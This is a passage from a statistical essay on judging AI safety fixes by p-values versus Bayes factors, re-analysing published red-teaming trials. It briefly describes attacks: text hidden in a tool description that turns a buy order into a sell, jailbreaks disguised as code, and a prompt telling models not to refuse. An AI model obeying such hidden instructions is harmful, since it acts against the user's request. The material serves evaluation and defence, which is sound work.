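Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per version, which seems too few for a safety test with rare failures. In the example, the judge misses a failure in 2.4% of responses from the version with the fix, so nearly half of all samples of 30 would contain no missed failure. The correction would then treat the judge as perfect for that version. Arawjo suggests a stopgap for small samples in which the judge and the human labels agree perfectly: adding two artificial items per version, one where the judge misses a failure and one where it reports a failure that isn't there.

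An analyst can also compute a Bayes factor from the corrected difference and its standard error, using the formula for an average. The number of human labels then limits how strongly the data can favour either hypothesis, however many responses the judge scores.

### Two hundred attacks from twenty templates

When evaluators produce attacks by rewording a smaller number of templates, the attacks are not independent and carry less information. The design effect measures the loss. With m attacks per template and a correlation of ρ between the outcomes of two attacks from the same template,

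design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of attacks by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose the 200 attacks on each version in the running example came from 20 templates with ten rewordings each, with separate templates for each version. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the effective sample size is about 71 per version. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.8 = 1.67, so z falls from 2.02 to 1.21.

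The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. The last two columns show approximate Bayes factors for the smaller sample, the first with uniform priors and the second with a bell-shaped prior on the log odds ratio with a scale of 1.

| Correlation within a template | Effective attacks per version | z | p-value | BF01, uniform priors | BF01, log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 2.02 | 0.044 | 1.6 | 0.54 |
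| 0.05 | 138 | 1.68 | 0.094 | 2.5 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 71 | 1.21 | 0.23 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 between attacks makes the result non-significant. At 0.2, the Bayes factor no longer favours a change under either prior. Mild dependence therefore matters as much here as the choice between the two methods.

Adding rewordings cannot make up for having too few templates. With 20 templates and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20 / 0.2 = 100, however many rewordings are added. At the same correlation, a script that generates 20,000 attacks from 200 templates would give an effective sample of at most 1,000. An analyst who entered 20,000 into either formula would greatly overstate the evidence.

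Standard errors that allow for clusters can be more than three times the usual ones, according to work by Evan Miller that Chandrahas (2026) cites in *evalci*. Chandrahas's software resamples whole clusters instead of single items. But 20 templates are still a small sample, and Bowyer and colleagues found that only their Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage in small samples. They simulated strong clustering, with an average correlation of about 0.6, so milder clustering should have less effect.

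Running the same templates on both versions also helps, because the difficulty of templates that are hard for both partly cancels out. The relevant correlation is then between changes in outcome, and it may be much lower.

### Looking at the results before the end

A significance test at the 0.05 level has a 5% false positive rate only if the team fixed the number of trials in advance. If a team instead runs its attacks in five equal batches, tests after each one and stops at the first significant result, a useless fix will come out significant about 14% of the time. The rate rises to 19% with ten batches, and Lindley noted that it approaches 100% as the number of batches grows without limit.

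*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) gives the example of an experimenter who has a p-value of 0.08 and adds up to four more batches of data, each a quarter the size of the original sample, stopping as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05. If there is no real effect, the experimenter will still get below 0.05 about one time in three.

The same paper argues that a Bayes factor needs no adjustment for such behaviour, so a reader can interpret it without knowing why the team stopped. The decision to stop depends only on the data already seen, so it multiplies the probability of the data under H0 and under H1 by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio.

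Some tests also limit false positives. In the paired design, H0 fully specifies the probability that a discordant pair favours the fix. If H0 is true, the probability that BF10 ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks the results. With a uniform prior, BF10 can reach 20 in favour of the fix only after at least eight discordant pairs, and only if all of the first eight favour the fix does it do so that early. Six in a row are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

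A Bayes factor of this kind is an e-value, a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 if H0 is true. If H0 is true, it therefore has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville shows that the chance of ever reaching 20 is still at most 5% however often a growing dataset is checked, provided that each new batch multiplies the running value by another e-value.

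The protection comes from the same multiplier that causes the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. With the unit-information prior, reaching a BF10 of 20 requires a z of about 3.3 with 100 measurements and 3.9 with 10,000. Because the required z rises with the number of measurements, a team cannot be sure of reaching it just by adding more.

The limit rises from 1 in 20 to 1 in 3 if a team stops when BF10 reaches 3. It is also weaker when H0 leaves a parameter unspecified, such as the shared failure rate of two separate groups of attacks. The limit then holds on average over the prior for that rate, but not necessarily for the model's actual rate.

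*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) separates three claims that people make when they call Bayes factors safe under optional stopping. The first is that the stopping rule doesn't affect the calculation. The second is that posterior probabilities are calibrated, so H0 is true in 62% of the cases where its posterior probability is 62%. The third is that the rate of false positives stays below a limit. Which of these claims hold depends on the models, the priors and the purpose of the analysis.

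The calibration claim is the one most likely to fail for safety fixes. It holds if the effects of real fixes follow the prior, and few people believe they follow a uniform prior. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) makes this objection to default priors, which analysts choose for convenience and don't actually believe. If real effects are much smaller than the prior suggests, the stated probabilities will be wrong by an amount that can depend on when the team stops testing.

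Some stopping rules barely distort even a p-value. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose adding trials until each model's interval reaches a width chosen in advance. The width depends mainly on the number of trials and hardly at all on which model is ahead. They also declare a winner only if the two intervals do not overlap. For two equally precise 95% intervals, this requires a z of about 2.8, so the result from the original 400 attacks would not qualify.

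### Testing many fixes on the same attacks

A team may also try several fixes on one held-out set and report the best. If it tests ten useless fixes independently, the chance that at least one will look significantly better than the original model is 22%. The chance is somewhat lower if all ten comparisons use the same baseline results, because their errors are then correlated.

Neither a Bayes factor nor an e-value by itself corrects for choosing among ten fixes. The argument about stopping covers only a single comparison that gains data over time. To keep the overall false-positive rate at or below 5%, the team could require an e-value of at least 200, instead of 20, before accepting any fix, or it could correct the p-values.

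Chandrahas applied such a correction to published scores for nine language models on 14,042 exam questions, treating each model's answers as a separate sample. After correction for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. One was the 0.8-percentage-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without the correction, this gap has a p-value of about 0.03, while uniform priors give a Bayes factor of about 10 to 1 for equal accuracy. The correction raised the p-value to 0.065, which removed the conflict.

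No correction of this kind is enough if the team reads the successful attacks and changes the fix to block them, because those attacks are then no longer held out. The fix may work on those 200 attacks but fail on new ones, and rerunning the same attacks thousands of times would only make both methods' results look stronger. The team needs a fresh set of attacks for the final test.

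## Published trials of safety fixes examined by both methods

How often the two methods disagree in practice depends on the results of real trials. Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 for trials that tested the same cases with and without a fix found three papers with enough detail for both calculations, and a fourth with a very large test set. These papers are not a random sample, and the searches did not cover AI companies' own safety reports.

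The searches found no safety paper that reports a Bayes factor. The nearest was *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), which estimates how often GPT-4o mini refuses 100 harmful prompts but does not test a fix. Its prior gives most weight to the model refusing any given prompt either nearly always or nearly never. Every Bayes factor below is therefore a new calculation from published counts, using the earlier formula for paired trials with a uniform prior unless another prior is named.

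### Fifteen tests of an agent harness

*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety fix for AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as file systems and trading accounts. The fix, called a harness, combines a written policy with a program that checks what the agent is about to do. In one attack, text hidden in a tool description turned a user's order to buy 45 shares into an order to sell. The harness blocked the sale because the user had asked to buy.

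An automated search produced a separate harness for each of five models in three domains (file systems, finance and telecoms). The researchers then ran 70 held-out attacks on each of the 15 combinations, with and without the harness. In half of the attacks the harmful request came from the user, and in the other half it was hidden in material the agent read.

Holding these attacks out mattered. The search includes a reviewer that rejects rules tied to particular file names or phrases. When the researchers removed it, the harnesses did at least as well on the tasks used in the search, but on held-out tasks their average score fell by 19.5 points. (The score is the percentage of ordinary tasks completed minus the percentage of attacks that succeed.)

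Li and colleagues used McNemar's test, which is designed for paired outcomes like these. The results for the model GLM-5 in finance show how the test works.

| | Attack succeeds with the harness | Attack fails with the harness |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack succeeds without it** | 5 | 10 |
| **Attack fails without it** | 2 | 53 |

The harness cut successful attacks from 15 to 7. McNemar's test excludes the 58 attacks that had the same outcome with and without the harness. It uses only the 12 discordant pairs, of which 10 favour the harness and 2 go against it.

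The p-value comes from the same calculation as in the earlier example with six discordant pairs. If the harness makes no difference, the probability that 10 or more of the 12 pairs favour it is 79/4,096, and doubling this for a two-sided test gives 0.039. With many discordant pairs an analyst can instead use

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

where b is the number of attacks the fix blocks and c is the number that succeed only with the fix.

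The number of discordant pairs also limits what a trial can detect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, gives a formula for the smallest difference that such a test would usually find, meaning about 80% of the time at the 5% level:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(d / n)

Here n is the number of cases and d is the share that are discordant. With 35 discordant pairs among 200 cases, the answer is 8.3 percentage points.

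The table adds Bayes factors to the published results for the harness, with values of BF10 above 1 favouring a change.

| Model and domain | Successful attacks out of 70, without / with | Blocked / newly successful | p-value | BF10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, file system | 7 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 0.016 | 16 |
| Sonnet 4.6, finance | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6, telecoms | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
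| GLM-5, finance | 15 / 7 | 10 / 2 | 0.039 | 4.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5, finance | 27 / 7 | 22 / 2 | 0.00004 | 2,400 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, file system | 55 / 31 | 26 / 2 | 0.000003 | 24,000 |
| Each of the other nine | 26–53 / 1–14 | 25–50 / 0–1 | below 0.0000001 | over 1 million |

The published counts are consistent with each other. They add up to 385 blocked attacks and 11 newly successful ones, and the difference of 374 matches the overall fall in successful attacks from 479 to 105. Recalculating the exact test also reproduces the p-value for every combination.

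In 13 of the 15 combinations, the significance test rejects "no change" and the Bayes factor favours a change. The weakest of these, GLM-5 in finance, still has a BF10 of nearly 5, because 12 discordant pairs are too few for the paradox to matter.

In the other two, Sonnet 4.6 already resisted all but one or two attacks. The exact test needs at least six discordant pairs to reach the 5% level, so no harness could have produced a significant improvement. The Bayes factors of 1.0 and 0.67 are just as uninformative. At a baseline failure rate of 2%, even a perfect fix would have to be tested on about 300 attacks to produce six discordant pairs.

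The totals alone for these two combinations could easily mislead an analyst. With uniform priors on both failure rates, the formula for separate samples gives odds of 13 to 1 for "no change" in finance and 18 to 1 in telecoms. This apparent evidence comes from the low failure rates, as in the earlier example with six failures and none.

### What the pooled result leaves out

Li and colleagues also pooled all 1,050 pairs, which gave 385 against 11 and a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁷⁸. That p-value comes from an approximation that is inaccurate this far into the tail of the distribution, and the exact calculation gives about 10⁻⁹⁸. The matching BF10 is about 10⁹⁵.

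Both calculations treat the 1,050 pairs as independent, but there are only 210 different attacks, each used on five models. This hardly matters here, because dividing the counts by five still leaves 77 against 2 and a BF10 above 10¹⁸.

The differences between attacks matter more than the average. Scams aimed at a financial adviser's clients succeeded 9 times out of 15 both with and without the harness. In these attacks, the user had asked the agent to email the named person and the harm came from the email's content, so checking whether the action matched the request did not help.

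The results also apply only to the harnesses tested. With Kimi-K2.5 as the target, the researchers had four models write harnesses for the same three domains. The share of successful attacks ranged from 5% to 18% depending on which model wrote the harness, compared with 55% without a harness. Neither a p-value nor a Bayes factor for one finished harness reflects this variation between harnesses, and Li and colleagues note that their intervals leave it out.

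The trial provides less evidence about whether the harness makes agents worse at ordinary tasks. Agents completed 373 of 449 ordinary tasks without the harness and 359 of 450 with it, a drop of 3.3 percentage points. If we treat these as separate samples, the p-value is 0.20, and the Bayes factor favours "no loss" by about 7 to 1 with uniform priors and 2.7 to 1 with the prior on the log odds ratio (scale 1). The 95% interval runs from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 8, so the data do not rule out a loss that users would notice, whether a team reports them as "no significant loss" or "moderate evidence of no loss".

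### Decoy images

*Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) tests whether sending an irrelevant image with each request strengthens an existing defence that works through image captions. The attacks disguise harmful requests as code or formal notation. The published table compares the same 100 prompts with and without the image for each combination of model and attack.

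In eight of the nine combinations, successful attacks fell sharply, for example from 83 to 10. The paper reports p-values but not the number of discordant pairs in each direction. The least decisive of the eight results was a fall from 55 to 26, with a p-value of 0.00002. Only two splits of the discordant pairs fit those figures, 37 against 8 and 38 against 9, and both give a BF10 above 2,000. In the ninth combination, successful attacks fell from 1 to 0, so there was one discordant pair and BF10 was exactly 1.

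### A fix for a faster but less safe model

*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through a few of many subnetworks called experts. Running fewer experts makes such a model faster, but the paper found that it can also make the model more likely to answer harmful requests, while barely changing its scores on accuracy benchmarks.

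In one of their smaller results, the two methods disagree in the opposite direction from the paradox. They sent 472 harmful requests to the model Qwen3-30B, first with its usual eight experts and then with four. Eight responses changed from safe to harmful and two from harmful to safe, so the number of harmful responses rose from 6 to 12. The p-value is 0.109, which is not significant, but BF10 is 2.1 in favour of a change. A bell-shaped prior on the log odds, with a standard deviation of 1, gives a similar value, 2.2.

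This comparison measures how much a speed-up reduces safety, not how well a fix works, but a small trial of a fix could easily produce the same counts. The two methods disagree only slightly. Someone who began with even odds would now give a real change a probability of 67%, which is little reason to ignore the significance test.

BF10 would rise to about 4 if the analysis assumed in advance that fewer experts can only make the model less safe. That assumption would have been wrong, because when the researchers wrapped the same requests in a prompt that told the model not to refuse, the cut to four experts changed 34 responses from harmful to safe and only 2 from safe to harmful.

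The fix, SafeStart, runs all the experts while the model reads the prompt and writes the first eight pieces of its answer, then runs fewer. For the main trial, the researchers collected 889 new harmful requests, put them in the prompt against refusing, and settled on their analysis before generating any responses. The table shows how the percentage of harmful responses changed on the three models where running fewer experts had done the most damage.

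| Model | Fewer experts, compared with the original | Fewer experts plus SafeStart, compared with the original | p-value for SafeStart against fewer experts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | +21.4 points | +0.6 points | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| OLMoE | +10.3 points | +0.8 points | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +5.8 points | +2.6 points | 0.037 |

For the first two models, the Bayes factor must agree with the test. Under H0, the probability of the exact split is at most half the two-sided p-value, and there are at most 889 discordant pairs. BF01 is therefore at most 890 × p / 2, so BF10 is more than a trillion in both cases.

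With DeepSeek-V2-Lite, SafeStart lowered the number of harmful responses by 29, or 3.3 percentage points. This difference and the p-value imply that 105 requests drew a harmful response only without SafeStart and 76 drew one only with it. For these 181 discordant pairs, BF01 is 1.06. The significance test rejects "no difference" while the Bayes factor very slightly favours it, which is about the mildest possible form of the classical conflict.

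A trial with this many discordant pairs usually detects only differences of about 4.2 points or more, according to the formula for McNemar's test. Changing the prior also removes the conflict. The BF10 is 1.5 with the bell-shaped prior and about 1.9 with a uniform prior that allows only an improvement.

Someone running the model may care more about how it compares with the original. Potraghloo and colleagues tested whether SafeStart kept the increase in harmful responses below 3 points, so their null hypothesis was an interval rather than a point. SafeStart passed on Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE. It failed on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the increase could have been as large as 4.4 points, even though it was significantly better than running fewer experts throughout.

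### The same p-value with more discordant pairs

Results from both papers show the Jeffreys–Lindley effect in real safety data. The two Ling-lite rows are further measurements of the loss from running fewer experts. The inferred counts are those for SafeStart.

| Comparison | Discordant pairs | Split | p-value | BF10, uniform prior | BF10, bell-shaped prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness on GLM-5, finance | 12 | 10 / 2 | 0.039 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
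| Ling-lite with 5 of 6 experts | 65 | 41 / 24 | 0.046 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Ling-lite with 3 of 6 experts | 112 | 68 / 44 | 0.029 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| SafeStart on DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 181 | 105 / 76 | 0.037 | 0.94 | 1.5 |

The first and last rows have almost the same p-value, but the Bayes factor gives moderate evidence for a change with 12 discordant pairs and practically no evidence either way with 181. None of the Bayes factors is strong, and those computed with the bell-shaped prior favour a change in every row.

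In the SafeStart data, who scored the responses made more difference than whether the analyst computed a p-value or a Bayes factor. On the first set of 472 requests, according to an automated judge's labels, running fewer experts changed 63 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's responses from safe to harmful and 32 from harmful to safe, which gives a p-value of 0.002 and a BF10 of 21. With human labels the p-value rose to 0.088. Counts of 27 and 15 fit that p-value and give a BF10 of about 1.

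Potraghloo and colleagues also ran unmodified models several times with the requests in a different order, because calculations on graphics processors are not perfectly repeatable. The results usually changed little, but in one rerun of DeepSeek-MoE-16B, 20 responses turned from harmful to safe and 3 turned the other way, which gives a p-value of 0.0005 and a BF10 of about 200 in favour of a change. Three more reruns also had fewer harmful responses than the first run, so the first run was probably unusually bad. A team that compared a useless fix with that first run could have reported a clear success by either method. Running the baseline several times is an easy way to guard against this error.

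### A drop of one point on a very large test set

The paradox should be easiest to find when a small effect is measured on a large test set. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) expanded 200 harmful requests into a benchmark of 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, including harmless prompts for comparison. They used it to test safety training built from a different set of requests. The training fine-tuned a model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers. The rate of successful attacks on Apertus-v1.5-8B fell from 2.3% to 1.3%.

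Whether the two methods disagree about this drop depends on how many independent trials the prompts count as. The main results give rates rather than paired counts, so the calculations below treat the two versions as separate samples.

If 100,000 harmful prompts counted as independent trials, the drop would be about 17 standard errors, and both methods would give overwhelming evidence of a change. But hundreds of prompts come from each original request. If each request counted as only one independent trial, there would be 200 trials per version, z would be about 0.75, and the drop would not be statistically significant.

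Between these extremes, when the effective sample is roughly 1,400 to 3,400 per version, the test rejects "no change" while the Bayes factor with uniform priors favours it, by as much as 11 to 1. The effective sample would be in that range if outcomes for prompts from the same request had a correlation of about 0.06 to 0.15. That is quite plausible, but it can't be checked from the published rates. The conflict disappears with the prior on the log odds ratio (scale 1), which suits rare failures better, because the Bayes factor then favours a change whenever the test is significant.

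For larger drops in the same paper, such details do not change the conclusion. On Olmo-3-7B, the same kind of training cut successful attacks from 21.5% to 2.9%. Even if each original request counts as only one independent trial, so that successful attacks fall from about 43 out of 200 to 6 out of 200, the uniform priors give a BF10 of more than a million.

### Which pattern is common

The three trials with usable counts or p-values contain 27 comparisons of a fix with no fix: 15 for the harness, nine for the decoy images and three for SafeStart on new requests. Both methods favour a change in 23 comparisons. Three have too few failures for either method to be informative, and one, SafeStart on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, has a significant result but a Bayes factor close to 1. No comparison has both a significant result and even moderate support for "no change".

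This agreement partly reflects which trials get published. Researchers are more likely to write up a fix that works well, and they tend to test it on models that fail often without it. But when a developer makes a small improvement to a model that already resists most attacks, a test of 70 or 100 attacks will usually yield too few discordant pairs, as it did for Sonnet 4.6. A test large enough to yield a hundred or more such pairs may well end with a p-value near 0.05 and a Bayes factor that depends on the prior.

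## Arguments over what each verdict measures

When a p-value and a Bayes factor disagree and neither contains an error, the dispute is about what counts as evidence, which statisticians and philosophers have argued over since the 1930s. The hypothetical evaluation with 20,000 attacks per version is the clearest example of the difference between the two measures. The failure rate fell from 12.1% to 11.4%, a gap of 0.65 percentage points with a standard error of 0.32. The p-value is 0.044, and uniform priors give a BF01 of 16.

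### Whether evidence has to be comparative

Jeffreys, Lindley, Wagenmakers and Ly hold that data count against a hypothesis only if some other hypothesis predicts them better. A p-value depends on H0 alone, so it can be small even when every alternative predicts the data worse. Jeffreys also objected that the test may reject a true hypothesis because it "has not predicted observable results that have not occurred", since a p-value includes the probability of differences larger than the one observed.

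Wagenmakers and Ly illustrate this with an example adapted from Jack Good. A bag holds ten balls, some white and some black, and someone draws a ball 19,000 times, putting it back each time. If 9,690 draws are white, or 51%, the p-value for the hypothesis that five of the balls are white is 0.006. But a bag of ten balls cannot be 51% white. The nearest alternative is six white balls, and five white balls make these draws about 10¹³⁵ times as probable as six do.

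Some safety fixes resemble the bag. Suppose a filter either works as designed and halves a failure rate of 12%, or fails to load and does nothing. An observed gap of 0.65 percentage points is two standard errors from the zero gap expected if the filter failed to load, and more than 16 from the six-point gap expected if it worked. An evaluator who knew these were the only possibilities should conclude that the filter did not load, despite the p-value of 0.044.

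This argument's weakness is that it assumes there are only two possibilities. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, points out that a comparison can favour a badly supported claim if its competitor is bad enough. If 30% of the swans in a sample are white, "90% of swans are white" does far better than "all swans are black", but neither describes swans well. Similarly, a filter that catches one failure in twenty would explain the 0.65-point gap better than a perfect filter or no filter. The usual H1 includes such a filter, because its prior covers every possible change, but a wide prior gives small changes so little weight that they barely affect the average.

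Part of Jeffreys's argument does not require Bayesian probability. Wagenmakers and Ly note that an analyst can lower alpha as the sample grows, accepting a few more missed effects in return for fewer false alarms. An analyst who minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates, instead of fixing alpha at 5%, gets thresholds much like Jeffreys's. With 20,000 attacks per version, the Bayes factor favours neither hypothesis at a z of 3.10, which corresponds to an alpha of about 0.002.

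Robert objects that significance testing offers no principle for how fast alpha should fall. Jeffreys did have one, because he showed that switching from one hypothesis to the other at a Bayes factor of 1 gives the fewest total mistakes if H0 is true half the time and real effects follow the prior. The second condition is plainly false for safety fixes when the priors on the two failure rates are uniform.

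### Which effect sizes a rejection supports

The economist Aris Spanos defends the significance test. In *Revisiting the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2019), he accepts that a large enough test will reject H0 because of a trivial effect, but he sees nothing wrong with that, since a sensitive test should detect small effects. The mistake, which he calls the fallacy of rejection, is to treat the rejection as evidence for an effect of some particular size.

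His remedy is a second calculation, called severity, which he developed with Mayo, a philosopher of science. Take the claim that the fix lowers the failure rate by more than γ points. Its severity is the probability that an evaluation of this size would have shown a smaller gap than the one observed, if the true drop were only γ. High severity means that a drop of γ or less would probably have produced a less impressive result. For the 20,000 attacks per version,

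severity = Φ((0.65 − γ) / 0.322)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a drop of more than 0.2 points, this is Φ(1.40) = 0.92.

| Claim: the fix lowers the failure rate by more than | Severity with 20,000 attacks per version | Severity with 200 attacks per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 points | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 points | 0.68 | 0.97 |
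| 1 point | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| 2 points | below 0.001 | 0.92 |
| 5 points | below 0.001 | 0.68 |

Both evaluations have a p-value of 0.044, but at a severity of 0.9 the larger one supports only a drop of more than 0.24 points, while the smaller one supports a drop of more than 2.4 points. One-sided confidence intervals would give the same numbers in calculations like this one. Mayo recommends also reporting at least one claim that the data do not support, such as a drop of more than one point in the larger evaluation.

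Spanos works through a case in which a theory predicts that exactly 20% of particle collisions will be of a particular type. Of 527,135 collisions, 106,298 were of that type, or 20.165%. The p-value is 0.0027, which is evidence against the theory, but a uniform prior gives a Bayes factor of 8 in its favour. At a severity of 0.9, the data support an excess of more than 0.095 percentage points over the predicted share. Judging whether an excess that small matters for the theory requires knowledge of physics.

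He also argues that the Bayes factor leads to a fallacy of its own. A share of 20.165% makes the data about 89 times as probable as a share of 20% does, so he thinks it is wrong to say that the data support 20%. Robert answers that nobody was interested in 20.165% before seeing the data, and that another run of the experiment would point to a different value. Robert is right about that particular number, but a theorist could have specified "slightly above 20%" in advance, and the uniform prior gives that possibility very little weight.

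Robert has three complaints about severity itself. The analyst must choose a severity threshold, such as 0.9, which is no less arbitrary than 0.05. The test starts out two-sided and becomes one-sided once the analyst has seen the direction of the effect in the data. Someone must also decide which effects are large enough to matter, which amounts to an unstated view of how bad it would be to be wrong.

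The threshold matters less if the team publishes the whole table. Mayo addresses the change of direction by treating a two-sided test as two one-sided tests and doubling the p-value to allow for choosing between them. The complaint about which effects matter is the strongest, because a team cannot use a severity calculation to determine whether a drop of 0.24 percentage points is worth having. It cannot use a Bayes factor for this either, but severity at least gives the team a figure in percentage points to judge.

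Van Dongen and two co-authors also object that a claim's severity ignores the starting expectation. "More than one point" has a severity of 0.14 whether the team first expected no change or a large deterioration. Mayo disagrees because the starting expectation is still the test's null hypothesis and affects the p-value. Using a remote starting expectation to argue for a large effect would also repeat the mistake in the swan example. A one-point drop explains the data far better than a five-point rise, but this isn't evidence that the drop was as large as one point.

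Severity also depends on the test's assumptions. Spanos (2023), in *Revisiting the ‘spurious significance’ associated with large data*, stresses that large samples give more trustworthy evidence only if those assumptions hold. If the judge were biased towards the version with the fix, the 0.98 in the first row of the table would be meaningless.

### How strong a Bayes factor of 16 is

Robert defends Bayesian testing against Spanos but has doubts about Bayes factors. He later wrote that Jeffreys's scale for grading them has "very little validation", because it uses the same cut-offs whatever the model, sample size and prior. He suggests comparing an observed Bayes factor with the values each hypothesis would tend to produce.

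By a simple version of this check, a BF01 of 16 is unusually weak support for H0 when the fix does nothing. If about 12% of attacks succeed with or without the fix, half of all evaluations with 20,000 attacks per version would give a BF01 above 99, and about 96% would give one above 16. The result is also unusual under H1. If the two failure rates came from the uniform priors, the observed gap would be within 2.02 standard errors of zero less than 2% of the time.

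Both hypotheses therefore predict this result badly, but the Bayes factor can't be used to detect that because it only compares them with each other. According to Wagenmakers and Ly, Jeffreys thought that such conflicts often mean that neither hypothesis is right and that the analyst should look for a third. The obvious third hypothesis here is that the fix has a small effect.

Robert prefers to treat the data as coming from a mixture of both models and estimate the weight of each, rather than choose between the two hypotheses.

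### Small real effects that the Bayes factor misses

The statistician José Bernardo objects that the Bayes factor will wrongly accept H0 when the true effect is small, only about as large as the standard error. Wagenmakers and Ly quote his objection.

The table shows how often this happens when the true drop is about two standard errors, the failure rate is about 12% and the priors are uniform.

| Attacks per version | True drop (percentage points) | Bayes factor favours "no change" | Significance test misses the drop |
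|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.5 | 59% | 48% |
| 20,000 | 0.65 | 86% | 48% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.065 | 96% | 48% |

The Bayes factor's error rate rises, but the drops it misses become smaller. With 20,000 attacks per version, it would almost never miss a two-point drop. How serious the objection is for a safety team therefore depends on whether the team would care about a drop of 0.65 points.

Jeffreys defended H0 as the better basis for prediction, even though it might be slightly wrong. Wagenmakers and Ly reproduce his example of a breeding experiment with 459 offspring of one type and 137 of the other, where genetic theory predicts a ratio of 3 to 1. A geneticist would keep using 3 to 1 rather than 459 to 137 to predict the next experiment, because the difference is probably noise.

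The same reasoning gives a rough threshold for a safety fix. An estimate from 20,000 attacks per version is typically off by about 0.32 points, while an assumption of no change is off by the size of the true drop. Assuming no change therefore predicts better, on average, if the true drop is below about 0.32 points. If the true drop is 0.65 points, the estimate predicts better, and following a Bayes factor that favours H0 would make predictions worse.

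Sprenger (2013), in *Testing a Precise Null Hypothesis*, argues that the purpose of the test should be prediction. In his view, a significance test on a huge sample will treat small uncontrolled biases as discoveries, and a Bayesian who gives an exact value such as zero its own probability misrepresents what anyone believes, because that value is hardly more credible than one right next to it. He recommends Bernardo's Bayesian Reference Criterion, which keeps the null hypothesis as a convenient simplification unless using it would make predictions too much worse.

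The criterion measures the loss as the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of future data under the true effect divided by their probability under H0. It averages this over the future data and over the effects that remain plausible. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a factor of ten in probability. With a flat prior on the change in the failure rate, k past attacks per version and m future ones, the expected loss is approximately

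(m/k) × (1 + z²)/2

If the team wants to predict an evaluation of the same size, m equals k, and the loss depends only on z, as a p-value does. It is 2.5 for both 200 and 20,000 attacks per version. If the team wants to predict the next 1,000 attacks on each version, the loss is 12.7 after the smaller evaluation but only 0.13 after the larger one. A team that assumed no change after the larger evaluation would therefore lose almost no accuracy in predicting the next 1,000.

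Sprenger considers this a convincing answer to the paradox, but Robert notes that the theory includes no threshold for an acceptable loss. The choice of m matters just as much and should be based on how the team will use the predictions.

### Whether a fix can do exactly nothing

These objections are weaker if a fix can leave the failure rate exactly unchanged. Sprenger doubts that this ever happens, since even the most unassuming placebo will have some minimal effect. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* quotes the statistician John Tukey, who called it foolish to ask whether two treatments differ, because they almost always do "for some decimal place".

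This is a reasonable view of a fix that changes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and further training shifts almost all of these probabilities at least slightly. If the model samples its words from these probabilities, each attack becomes slightly more or less likely to succeed, and the overall failure rate stays the same only if the increases and decreases cancel exactly. A model that always picks the most probable word might still respond to every attack in a finite test set as it did before the fix, but a wider range of attacks would probably reveal a difference.

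An output filter has an effect of exactly zero, making the point null true, if it failed to load or only blocks phrases that the model never produces. Every response then reaches the user unchanged. The team can check this by running the filter on saved responses and counting how many it blocks. If it blocks none, it had no effect on those responses. One correctly blocked harmful response proves that the effect is not exactly zero, without any significance test or Bayes factor.

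Jeffreys would reply that keeping H0 does not mean being certain of it, and that the burden of proof is on whoever proposes the more complicated hypothesis. This justifies starting from "no change" as a working assumption, but not assigning a 50% probability to an effect of exactly zero when the fix has altered billions of weights. For such a fix, the point null is at best shorthand for "the change is too small to matter".

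Exactly zero works as shorthand for a negligible effect only if the effects that are too small to matter are also small compared with the standard error. If the team does not care about changes of less than one point, zero is a good stand-in with 200 attacks per version, where the standard error is 3.2 points, but a poor one with 20,000, where it is 0.32. Sprenger calls this failure in large samples perhaps the toughest challenge the paradox poses for Bayesians.

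### A null hypothesis with a margin

Lovric argues that analysts should openly state the margin δ that defines the interval null, the hypothesis that the true change is no larger than δ in either direction. The alternative is that the change is larger. The p-value then has to allow for every change within the margin, and the Bayes factor compares the average probability of the data over changes inside the margin with the average over changes outside it.

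A significance tester can use an equivalence test to show that a change is negligible. The analyst tests two one-sided hypotheses, that the fix lowers the failure rate by at least a margin δ and that the fix raises the rate by at least δ. If the analyst rejects both, they conclude that the change is within the margin. At the 5% level, this happens when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −δ and δ.

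The table uses a margin of one percentage point. The Bayesian figures come from a single bell-shaped prior on the change, centred on zero with a standard deviation of five points. This prior gives the interval null an initial probability of 16%.

| | 200 attacks per version | 20,000 attacks per version |
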